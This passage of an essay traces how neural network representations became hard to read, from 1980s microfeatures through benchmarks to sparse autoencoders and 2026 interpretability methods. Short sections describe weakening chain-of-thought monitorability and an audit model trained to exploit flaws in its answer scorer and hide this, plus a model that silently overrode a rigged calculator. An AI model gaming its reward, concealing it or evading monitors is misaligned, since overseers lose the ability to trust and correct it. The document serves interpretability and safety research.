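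Evidence from full-sized networks is harder to interpret, because nobody has a complete list of their features. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that early layers of language models hold many features in superposition, while middle layers include dedicated units for some high-level features. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the most active 30% of units in the language model GPT-2 for each of two classes of film review, and found that the two sets overlapped by more than 60%. This suggests that the two classes share units, but two random sets of that size would overlap by 30% on average, and a unit that is active on almost any text would be in both sets.

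Polysemantic units alone don't prove superposition either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that features can fail to line up with the axes even when there are no more features than units, as in the rotation by 45 degrees.

### Sparsity in 1986 and now

The coarse code, the word sets and superposition all rely on sparsity because shared units cause errors only when the things that share them occur together. Rare things can therefore share units. Each scheme also needs a nonlinear step to remove the weaker signals. In the word network, this step is the rule that all *u* units must agree, and in the toy models it is the negative constant followed by ReLU.

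Greater rarity reduces errors more sharply in the word network than in superposition. With two features in one unit, halving *p* cuts the errors to a quarter. In the word network with *w* and *u* both at 5, halving *p* from 0.01 to 0.005 makes a false positive about 31 times less likely, because it requires five independent coincidences instead of one. The comparison slightly favors the word network, which handles only one word at a time, whereas in superposition any number of features might be on together.

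Coarse coding and superposition also differ in what shares a unit, and this matters most for readability. In a coarse code, a unit responds to neighbouring items, so its label is vague but still describes one region, such as "roughly here". The code fails when neighbouring items are present together. Superposition works best when features that share a direction almost never occur together, so a unit might stand for "French legal terms or baseball scores". Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to put features that rarely occur together in opposite directions and to keep features that often occur together at right angles.

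Many features of language are rare. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about some of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens (words or pieces of words). They also derive a lower bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If each feature is active a fraction *q* of the time, the number of dimensions needed per feature is at least proportional to −*q* log *q*. Reducing *q* from 10% to 0.1% lowers this bound by a factor of 33. By contrast, half the people in Hinton's family trees were English, so there would have been little benefit in making features that common share a unit.

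### Is opacity unavoidable?

Rotation makes unreadable units almost certain in a linear layer, but these are the easiest to repair, because rotation destroys no information and anyone who knows the rotation *R* can reverse it. With an activation function, the layer can no longer be rotated freely, though two features can still land on the same unit by chance. These collisions are not mathematically necessary, and they become rarer as the number of units grows.

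Of these causes, only superposition makes it impossible to label every unit cleanly, and only when the network represents more features than it has units. A designer could prevent this by adding units or accepting more errors. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy networks by penalising activity in the hidden layer, which raised the error. They suspect that removing it from a large language model with a fixed number of units would hurt performance substantially. But they also point out that the real limit is computation, and that a network with many more units, most of them inactive at any moment, might not need superposition. Units are therefore likely to be hard to read where features are numerous and rare and units are scarce, but this need not be true of all neural networks.

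Features in superposition can also be readable when the units are not. In the pentagon, the label "A" fits a direction exactly as well as it would fit a dedicated unit, as long as A is on alone. But the directions are hard to find. Without superposition, an analyst could identify one direction, remove it from the activations and look for the next. Removing A's direction from the pentagon leaves only unit 2, where B and C both point up and D and E both point down, so direction no longer separates B from C or D from E.

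Sometimes nobody could recover the features even with a full list of their directions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of red, green and blue as three evenly spaced directions in a plane. A dark red, with a third of full red and no green or blue, lands on the same point as a salmon pink, with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. The later layers receive only that point, so the network can't use the difference either.

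## Why did the field stop requiring readable representations?

Superposition and rotation make trained networks hard to read. Researchers came to prefer these networks anyway because learned features gave better results and, by the 2010s, much of the field judged a network only by its answers. In 1986 anyone who wanted labelled units could have them by choosing the microfeatures, but by the 2010s few people who built networks for practical use still did this.

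### What it cost to choose features by hand

There is little direct evidence of how much effort it took to design readable representations by hand. Rumelhart and McClelland needed two years to find a usable code for English verbs, and McClelland and Kawamoto said they would have preferred a network that learned its own microfeatures.

Expert systems, the commercial programs of the period that reasoned from stored facts and if-then rules, provide more evidence. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reports AI researcher Roger Schank's complaint that people had to enter every relationship by hand. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered the connection between such diseases and sex. A missing microfeature causes similar errors in a network, because two items that differ only in that property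 get the same pattern.

Filling in the table of features was probably much easier than deciding which features to use. Suppose one person describes 18,000 words by 30 yes-or-no features and spends ten seconds on each answer. The 540,000 answers take 1,500 hours, which is less than a working year. Rumelhart and McClelland could take a ready list of features for speech sounds from phonetics, but there was no agreed list for the meanings of words.

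### A new standard of success

Funding for AI collapsed in the late 1980s. According to Koch and Peterson, DARPA, the US defence research agency and the field's main funder, then replaced large open-ended grants with money for measurable progress on set tasks, such as machine translation. The benchmark grew out of this change. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes it as something to predict, a shared dataset divided into training and test examples, a measure of accuracy, and a public ranking.

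This format does not depend on what a network's units stand for, and neither does the error that backpropagation reduces. Researchers were now choosing between networks by much the same standard that training uses to set weights.

Drawing on 45 interviews and an analysis of 90,000 papers, Koch and Peterson conclude that benchmarks narrowed the field's aims to predictive accuracy and pushed out others, including explainability. The change in funding and evaluation is well documented, but it is less clear that explainability had been a shared requirement before. Koch and Peterson do not include it in their examples of the values early AI researchers disagreed about, which are realism about the brain or the mind, parsimony and mathematical formalism.

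Connectionists had also always had more than one aim. The past-tense network was meant to explain how children learn the past tense, so its mistakes mattered as much as its successes. But Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, notes that researchers already expected networks to do well at tasks that are hard to program, such as recognising speech. Reproducing a child's mistakes is of little use in a working speech recogniser.

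### From semantic features to word vectors

McClelland and Kawamoto described each noun by eight properties they chose themselves. The statistical language models of the following years used no properties and instead estimated the probability of the next word by counting how often it had followed the previous two or three words in a collection of text. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) explains why this method could not be extended to much longer sequences. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words, and almost none of them occur in any text. A model that treats each word as a separate symbol also learns nothing about "dog" from sentences about "cat".

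In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave each word a vector, a list of between 30 and 100 numbers that start out random. Their network learns as follows:

1. It looks up the vectors of the last few words and joins them end to end.
2. It turns the joined list into a probability for every word in the vocabulary, usually with the help of a hidden layer.
3. Backpropagation carries the error back through the weights and into the vectors, so the network learns the features of the words while it learns to use them.

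Hinton's family-tree network had represented people as vectors on a tiny scale. Each person's vector consisted of the six weights leading out of that person's input unit. Schüle traces the idea back to this network.

Bengio and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. On the Brown corpus, a standard collection of about a million words, the best counting model had a perplexity of 312. The best version of the network, which averaged its predictions with those of a simpler counting model, had a perplexity of 252. On 14 million words of news text, the network lowered perplexity less, from 117 to 109. Five passes through that text took three weeks on 40 processors.

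So learned features did better than no features. Bengio and colleagues did not test hand-made semantic features, although they mention that one could use them as starting values for the vectors. Their 2003 results therefore don't show that learned features were better than microfeatures for words, which few people thought worth testing.

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google removed the hidden layer to save computation. Their method, word2vec (2013), learns to predict a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word, and it could process 1.6 billion words in less than a day. A typical vector has 300 numbers. The best-known result is that differences between the vectors carry meaning:

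vector(king) − vector(man) + vector(woman) ≈ vector(queen)

Mikolov and colleagues tested their models on 19,544 questions of this kind, about half of them on grammar, such as the comparative of an adjective. Their best model got about 66% right. They excluded the three words in each question as possible answers, which makes the task easier than the formula suggests.

The individual numbers in a word2vec vector usually have no label. Word2vec compares two vectors only by their dot product, so rotating all the vectors together changes no predictions, as with a layer of linear units. The rotation also preserves the analogies, because it turns "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" in the same way. Training therefore gives no reason for any one of the 300 numbers to mean "royal" or "female", though the step from "man" to "woman" still points in roughly the same direction as the step from "king"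 to "queen".

Smolensky had done the same kind of subtraction with the cup of coffee, and could read the remainder because every microfeature had a name. The subtraction works just as well on word vectors, whose dimensions have no names, but the researcher has to supply the meaning by choosing the pairs of words. Someone who never thinks of comparing "king" with "queen" will not find the direction that separates them by looking at the numbers.

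Current language models still start from learned word vectors, then change them from layer to layer according to the surrounding words. In Schüle's example, "play" ends up with one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play".

### Image recognition in 2012

In image recognition, hand-designed features worked, but learned features replaced them within about two years. SIFT, a widely used hand-designed method, divides a small patch of an image into 16 cells and records how strongly the edges in each cell run in each of eight directions. Each of the 128 numbers has a plain meaning, such as "vertical edges in the top left cell". The strongest systems then combined the numbers from many patches into lists of many thousands of numbers, which were far harder to put into words.

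The main contest used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. A program had five guesses at which of 1,000 classes a picture belonged to, and it made an error if none was right. Nobody entered a deep network before 2012, and *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) gives 25.8% as the best error rate up to then. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep network, now called AlexNet. Its error rate was 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks.

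In *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), an anonymous computer vision researcher describes the announcement. The researcher recalls that the leading figures in the field believed "you have to know how to explain why" a system takes each step, and to understand the features it uses. Then a newcomer arrived with a "big black box" and beat them all. The researcher was speaking more than five years later and clearly enjoys the story, and the account's figure of 100 million parameters is too high, since AlexNet had about 60 million. But the researcher also recalls that the three best conventional entries were within 0.65 points of one another. If so, ten years of refining designed features had reached a plateau.

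Part of the network was still readable. Krizhevsky and colleagues printed the 96 filters of the first layer as small pictures, and most of them plainly respond to edges at a certain angle or to patches of colour. The network had learned features close to those the designers of SIFT had chosen. The features in the later layers had no such obvious labels.

Opinion changed so fast because of the benchmark, ImageNet, as well as the better results. Dotan and Milli point out that Jürgen Schmidhuber's group had won four computer vision contests with deep networks in the preceding 16 months, with much less effect on opinion. ImageNet had 1.46 million pictures in 2010, while its main predecessor had fewer than 20,000, and success on such a large dataset persuaded people that the method would work elsewhere. The machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls in *Perspectives on the State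 and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that deep learning carried a stigma, and that it took striking results on a widely understood benchmark to change minds.

Olazaran argued in 1991 that technical superiority is the outcome of a scientific controversy and so can't be its cause. That seems too strong for 2012, because a ten-point lead on a shared test is hard to explain away, but the argument fits the choice of test better. Dotan and Milli argue that the field also came to prefer evaluation with large datasets and a lot of computing power, the conditions in which deep networks do best. A contest that scored entries on explaining each decision, or on learning from a hundred pictures, might have had a different winner.

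### Data, computing power and size

Computing power explains the rise of opaque networks in the 2010s better than it explains their revival in the 1980s. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) observed that the influential demonstrations of new networks all ran on small computers and could easily have been done in 1970. One of them took 2,232 training cycles to learn whether two binary inputs differ. Papert, who had written a famous critique of early networks with Minsky, attributed the revival to cultural fashion and warned that networks "scale very badly", though they have since scaled extremely well.

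Dotan and Milli reproduce OpenAI's estimate that the computing power used for notable AI results doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. Over two years, computing power grows about 130-fold at the faster rate, compared with twofold at the slower one. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their results would improve if they simply waited for faster processors and bigger datasets.

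The table shows how the size of the networks changed. The first two figures follow from the layer sizes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) gives the size of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes training a trillion-weight model to reason.

| Network | Year | Weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family trees (30 hidden units) | 1986 | 576 | Hinton |
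| NETtalk (80 hidden units) | 1987 | about 18,000 | Sejnowski and Rosenberg |
| AlexNet (about 650,000 units) | 2012 | about 60 million | Krizhevsky and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Brown and colleagues |
| Trillion-parameter reasoning model | 2026 | 1 trillion | *Ring-Zero* |

At one weight per second, a person could look at every weight in the family-tree network in under ten minutes, but would need about 32,000 years for the last network in the table. Hinton read networks by printing the weights and looking at them, a method that would fail at that size even if every unit had a label.

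### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known argument that this outcome was inevitable is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from reward. It argues that general methods that use more computation have always eventually beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher. But as computing gets cheaper, the hand-built system reaches a limit, partly because its complexity makes the extra computing harder to use.

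Sutton's cases are chess, Go, speech and vision. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In the 1970s, speech systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical ones. Rumelhart and McClelland also built knowledge of phonemes into their Wickelfeatures.

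Sutton's second lesson is that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them and build in only the methods that can discover them. This may be good advice for building systems, but what a network discovers can still be readable. Hinton's network, for example, learned to represent generation and nationality, which are both simple ideas.

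Recent work provides another example supporting the essay. *Ring-Zero* found that a 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward to learn to structure and check its answers, while a trillion-parameter model learned to do both without that reward.

Several researchers accept Sutton's history but argue that AI still depends on human knowledge. A week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in *A Better Lesson* that people designed convolution, which lets a network apply the same filters across a whole image. People also choose the architecture, the training data and the labels, so in Brooks's view the human work has only moved into these choices. Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Neurocompositional computing*, similarly attribute much of the progress since the 1980s to structure built into convolutional networks and transformers, as well as to data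 and computing power.

Rogers (2026) argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that scale has made the field more dependent on human knowledge. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs, but people had to write every sentence that a language model learns from. Sutton partly agrees. In Patel's 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he described language models as using massive computation and also a lot of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

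Others doubt that the lesson holds everywhere. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that it applies where conditions are stable and data plentiful, and that simple methods with built-in domain knowledge do better when conditions shift. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites a study by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh of networks that predict the forces between atoms. Networks with the symmetries of physics built in kept their advantage as they grew. This is stronger evidence against Sutton's essay than Brooks's point is, because the essay is consistent with built-in structure that helps only at small scale.

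None of the replies involves a return to microfeatures, though. Although designers still put a great deal into these networks, almost none of it would make a hidden unit readable. Convolution determines where a network applies a filter but not what the filter detects. Training text contains human knowledge but no labels for hidden units.

### Did the field abandon readable networks?

One explanation is that researchers gave up readability for performance. The vision researcher's story is the most vivid evidence for this, and Koch and Peterson's history of benchmarks is the most systematic. Something similar seems to be happening outside AI. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that since 2015 deep learning has grown faster than scientific output as a whole in all four broad domains studied, while linear and logistic regression, in which each coefficient belongs to a named variable,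 have stagnated or fallen behind.

But most of this evidence is about methods other than readable neural networks. The vision researchers gave up designed image features, the expert-system companies gave up rules, and scientists are moving away from regressions.

The other account is that little was lost, because networks had been readable only when they were tiny or when somebody had written the labels. Among the participants' own statements, Papert's complaint about toy problems comes closest to this view, though it was about whether networks would scale, not whether people could read them. The networks are better evidence, since many hidden units had no clear label even in NETtalk and the family-tree network, and Mozer and Smolensky were already describing the inside of a network as "goo" in 1989. According to Cardon and colleagues, when someone asked Yann LeCun in 2012 whether the winning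 networks were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, he answered that they were exactly the same.

For networks that learn their own features, the second account is closer to the truth. A researcher who moved from NETtalk to AlexNet lost very little readability, because NETtalk had little to begin with. Some researchers had held that one should be able to explain a system's features before trusting its results, and "abandoned" better describes what happened to that standard. Even then, they still wanted explanations after they stopped requiring them. Smolensky and colleagues list extreme opacity among the generally recognised faults of current systems.

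The second account leaves out the labelled networks of Feldman's group at Rochester. Other scientists rejected these networks in the 1980s, partly because they were so explicit, and well before benchmarks or large datasets could have settled the question. The networks were also small and wired by hand, so their rejection doesn't show how much worse a large readable network would have performed than an opaque one.

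## How do present methods recover readable features, and are these microfeatures?

People now run opaque language models as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. A common safeguard is to have a second model monitor the agent's actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties this safeguard depends on are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies better pretraining as one cause, because it improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down. These trends give researchers a practical reason to read the activations themselves.

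### From circuits to directions

According to Grindrod's *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 to explain a trained network by finding its features, which are activation patterns that a person can interpret, and the circuits that connect them. Hinton and colleagues had described their networks in similar terms in 1986, as microfeatures joined by microinferences. But Olah's group wanted to find features and circuits that the network's designers had not chosen.

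Many single units, the obvious place to look for features, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In the image network Inception v1, one unit responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If superposition is the cause, the features are directions in the space of unit activations, and an analyst has to find them without knowing in advance how many there are or what they stand for.

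### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct the activations of another network. Unlike in Pollack's autoencoders, the hidden layer is usually larger than the input, and a penalty keeps most of its units at zero. Each hidden unit corresponds to one direction in the other network's activations, and researchers call both the unit and the direction a feature.

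The analyst first runs the language model on a large amount of text and records the activations of one layer. Each recording is a list of numbers **x**, with one number per unit. The autoencoder then computes how active each feature *i* is:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · (**x** − **b**) + *c*ᵢ)

Here **e**ᵢ is a list of weights, *c*ᵢ is a constant that is usually negative, so that weak matches count as zero, and **b** is a fixed list that the autoencoder subtracts from every recording. It rebuilds the recording by adding up the directions **d**ᵢ of the active features, each in proportion to its activity:

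**x̂** = **b** + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ **d**ᵢ

Backpropagation adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the loss, which has one term for errors and one for activity:

loss = |**x** − **x̂**|² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The constant λ sets how heavily activity is penalized. Every **d**ᵢ has length 1, since otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by making the directions long and the activities tiny.

Elhage and colleagues' pentagon, which stores five features in two units, shows what the penalty does. When only feature A is on, the units hold (1, 0). The table compares four ways to rebuild this recording from the pentagon's directions, with **b** at zero and λ at 0.1.

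| Features used to rebuild (1, 0) | Squared error | Total activity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B and E, at 1.62 each | 0 | 3.24 | 0.324 |
| A, at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A, at 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0975 |

B and E together rebuild the recording perfectly because their upward and downward parts cancel, so only the penalty makes A the better answer. The penalty also makes the best value for A slightly too low, which contributes to the method's errors.

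The penalty helps the autoencoder find the directions. Suppose it had learned four directions, a positive and a negative one along each of the two units. It could still rebuild everything, but B alone would need 0.31 + 0.95 = 1.26 of activity and C alone would need 0.81 + 0.59 = 1.40. The average over the five features would be 1.26, compared with 1 for the pentagon's own directions. Training therefore moves the directions towards the features, provided the features are usually on one at a time.

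Features recovered this way have no names. To name one, the analyst collects passages in which it is active and looks for what they share, much as Berkeley did with his bands. When there are many thousands of features, a language model usually does this.

### 512 units, 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues trained a language model with a single layer of 512 such units, recorded 8 billion activations, and trained autoencoders of different sizes on them. They studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

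One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the text, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The feature sometimes misses the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature is active instead. No single unit responds to Arabic script in this way. 27 units contribute noticeably to the feature's direction, and the unit whose activity most closely matches the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

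A readable label also has to predict what the feature does. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. When they held it at a high value, the model produced text that matched the label. This is strong evidence because the autoencoder is trained only on the layer's activations, not on their effect on the output. A second model, trained from different random weights, had a feature whose activity correlated with this one's at 0.91.

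The Arabic feature was an easy case that the researchers had picked. To judge typical features, Adam Jermyn, one of the team, scored 162 features and units without knowing which were which. The examples ranged evenly from weak to strong activity. The median unit scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not guess what it stood for. The median feature scored 12, and the group considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

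One rater from the project is weak evidence, but an automated test also favored features over units, by a smaller margin. Anthropic's model Claude read a description of each feature or unit and predicted which words that feature or unit makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for units, where chance is 50%.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and attribution graphs

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a leading language model. Chalmers (2025) reports in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable when Claude itself judged them. There were features for Rwanda, sadness, the chemist Rosalind Franklin and just over half of London's 32 boroughs. When the researchers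 amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model talked about the bridge constantly and identified itself as the bridge.

A list of active features doesn't explain how a network gets from one feature to another, and neither did Hinton's labels for the family-tree network. Attribution graphs, which two Anthropic papers introduced in 2025, partly explain this. They use a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns to use each layer's input to predict what that layer adds, with one set of features for the whole model. The graph shows roughly how much each active feature is estimated to have contributed to later features and to the answer.

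In Grindrod's example, the model has to complete "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". The attribution graph shows features for capitals and for states, then one for Texas, which raises the probability of "Austin". This resembles a chain of microinferences, but an analyst has to draw a new graph for each prompt, whereas the weights between microfeatures were the same for every input.

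### The methods of 2026

Anthropic was still developing sparse autoencoders in mid-2026, according to its *Circuits Updates* (2026). But the most striking results of the year came from two newer Anthropic methods, neither of which has a dictionary of unlabelled features that someone must interpret afterwards.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the layer of features with ordinary text. One copy of the language model receives an activation and writes a description of it in a few paragraphs. Another copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds:

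loss = |**h** − rebuilt(description(**h**))|²

This formula doesn't require the description to make sense to a person, and some early runs degenerated into gibberish. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries of the text that had produced each activation. They also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. This hardly affected the rebuilding, so the second copy seems to rely on what the words mean.

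The method helped explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before any possible clue in the user's message. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found English translations of foreign-language questions paired with untranslated answers.

In another case, a user asked for a sum whose answer is 491, and a rigged calculator returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this, since a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

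The descriptions also contain many false statements. For an input about Korean historical records, one description named a particular source that the text does not mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. A person can check claims about the text by reading it, but has no such check for claims about what the model has inferred.

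Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from words instead. For every token in the model's vocabulary, their "Jacobian lens" finds the direction that makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later. They compute how a small change in one layer's activation **h** changes the final layer, and average the result over a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix *J* for each layer, and the lens scores the vocabulary with

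softmax(*W* norm(*J***h**))

where norm rescales its input and *W* is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into words. The averaging matters because it removes whatever an activation leads to in only one particular context.

When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens gave high scores to words such as "halfway" and "done", although neither appeared in the question or the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". When the researchers suppressed these directions, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning, so the directions affect its reasoning.

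The lens needs no labelling because each direction comes with a word. But it misses any concept that takes more than one token to express, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It also cannot show most of the model's features.

### Reconstruction errors

All autoencoders lose some information, so Bricken and colleagues measured the loss by running their model with the autoencoder's output in place of the real activations. With 4,096 features, the model kept 79% of the layer's normal benefit for predicting text. With 131,072 features it kept 94.5%, but that meant 256 features for each unit. They warn that the remainder may consist of a long tail of rare features, in which case each further percentage point would require more features than the last.

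Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their text descriptions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. This is a different measure, so it doesn't show which method is better. The descriptions leave out at least a fifth of the variation.

### Features that split and merge

The number of features also affects what each one represents. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a code that stores data as letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three, and with 16,384 many more. One of their larger sets has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical prose. The researchers suggest that a smaller set may be a summary of a larger one.

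Grindrod describes how compound features can take the place of simple ones in a larger autoencoder. If a small autoencoder has features for circle, square, red, blue and green, a larger one may replace these with six, such as "blue square" and "red circle", so that only one has to be active at a time. This happens because the loss penalises total activity. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and both have activity 1, the total is 2, but a single feature pointing midway between them needs an activity of only about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the compound, even though a person would call the two simple properties more basic.

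The penalty can also damage a general feature. A feature for women's names and another for the name "Lily" would both be active on "Lily". The autoencoder can reduce the penalty by learning "women's names other than Lily" in place of the general feature. The label "women's names" then looks right in nearly every example but fails on "Lily". Autoencoders that also have to rebuild the activations from small subsets of their features have less of both problems.

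### Features that depend on the random seed

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran a much larger version of the test that Sejnowski and Rosenberg applied to NETtalk. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had a direction within about 46 degrees of it. A match this close is unlikely to happen by chance, because unrelated directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart.

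On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features appeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and more often stood for surface details, such as a fragment of a word. Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

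However, the unstable features together covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, but each run divided that region into different directions, much as the rotated units had done with "animate" and "plural". As in NETtalk, the larger structure was more reproducible than its parts.

Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, could predict well from six statistics of a single training run which features would reappear in other runs, so an analyst need not train dozens of autoencoders to find out which features to trust. The best predictor was how close a feature's direction lies to those of other features. Features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear than isolated ones.

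### Comparisons with simple baselines

A more serious doubt is how much the training achieves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions in which one half keeps its random starting values. In one test, where a classifier had to recognise a property of the text from just five features, the partly random versions scored only 3% to 8% lower. Another version, whose directions could move only slightly from their random starting points, rebuilt activations about as well as the fully trained autoencoders.

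These results show that good reconstruction and classification scores are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. The learned features may still be meaningful, since random directions would be unlikely to reappear in run after run.

Plausible labels are weak evidence too. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which a language model produced convincing labels for the features of autoencoders trained on a network with random weights. Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar control, shuffling the weights of their small model, and found many features for single words but could make little sense of the rest. The results may differ because Bricken and colleagues relied on people to judge the features, while Heap and colleagues used a language model.

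Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether text descriptions and sparse autoencoders help an AI investigator find the underlying reason for a model's behaviour. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scores its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. Text descriptions raised the investigator's success rate in most conditions, and with them it could succeed even without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition.

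The researchers were testing their own method and had deliberately trained the autoencoder on general text. In earlier work with this model, investigators had succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model. But someone auditing an unfamiliar model may not know what data to include.

### Are these features microfeatures?

Microfeatures and the features that present methods recover are closely related. In both cases, a concept is a pattern of smaller meaningful parts, and the aim is to explain behaviour by how these parts influence one another. The differences are easiest to see in a table.

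| | Microfeature in a designed network | Feature from a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | the designer, before training | training, within a number and penalty set by the researcher |
| What carries it | one unit | a direction across many units |
| How context enters | through the choice of active units | through the choice of active features, and often in a feature's own label |
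| How people know its effects | from the wiring, as far as they can read the weights | by removing or amplifying it |

Lachter and Bever's complaint about built-in linguistics largely doesn't apply to recovered features. Nobody built a feature for Arabic script into Bricken's model or its autoencoder. But the researcher still has some influence over the features by choosing how many to extract. An autoencoder with 512 features has one for base64, while one with 4,096 has three. A person or another model writes the labels, which may fit the features badly.

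A sparse autoencoder also turns directions back into units, giving each feature its own hidden unit, as the onion network did for each microfeature. But the directions of related features usually overlap, whereas the onion network's units were independent of one another. This changes where the network's knowledge of similarity is stored.

In that network, a fact about chimpanzees carried over to gorillas at half strength through the microfeatures they shared. Suppose a language model instead had one feature for chimpanzees and another for gorillas, with directions of length 1 at 60 degrees to each other. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so training on the chimpanzee feature would also affect the gorilla feature at half strength. A list of active features would show only two separate labels, so an analyst would have to measure the angle between the directions to explain the effect.

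Many of these features are too large to be microfeatures. Those for Rwanda, Rosalind Franklin and the Golden Gate Bridge belong to what Smolensky called the conceptual level. A unit for the bridge looks more like one of Feldman's labelled units, or even a grandmother neuron, than a microfeature such as "has no tail". Other features are smaller than a word, such as one for the ending "-ing", so the autoencoder mixes levels that the connectionists kept apart.

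### Does a word's meaning consist of features?

Grindrod asks whether features could be the parts a language model uses to build word meanings. "King" might consist of *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, each to some degree. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove *ferocious* from "lion" and add *cuddly*. The main argument for this view is that the autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding up features.

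Grindrod replies with an analogy in which someone prints each English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips would match, and one could rebuild many words by recombining them, but the strips would not be parts of what the words mean. The analogy is unfair in one respect, as Grindrod partly concedes, because people can often interpret features, unlike strips.

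The features themselves are stronger evidence. In the third sentence of *Moby Dick*, the word "growing" visibly activates only four features of Bricken's autoencoder, which stand for forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs to do with the body. These describe the word's role in the sentence quite well, but the first carries nearly all of the meaning, and it only represents the word itself. A random sample of features from a Google model included ones for roofing materials, air conditioning and video compression standards, which are unlikely building blocks for other meanings. When there are tens of millions of features, there are more features than words.

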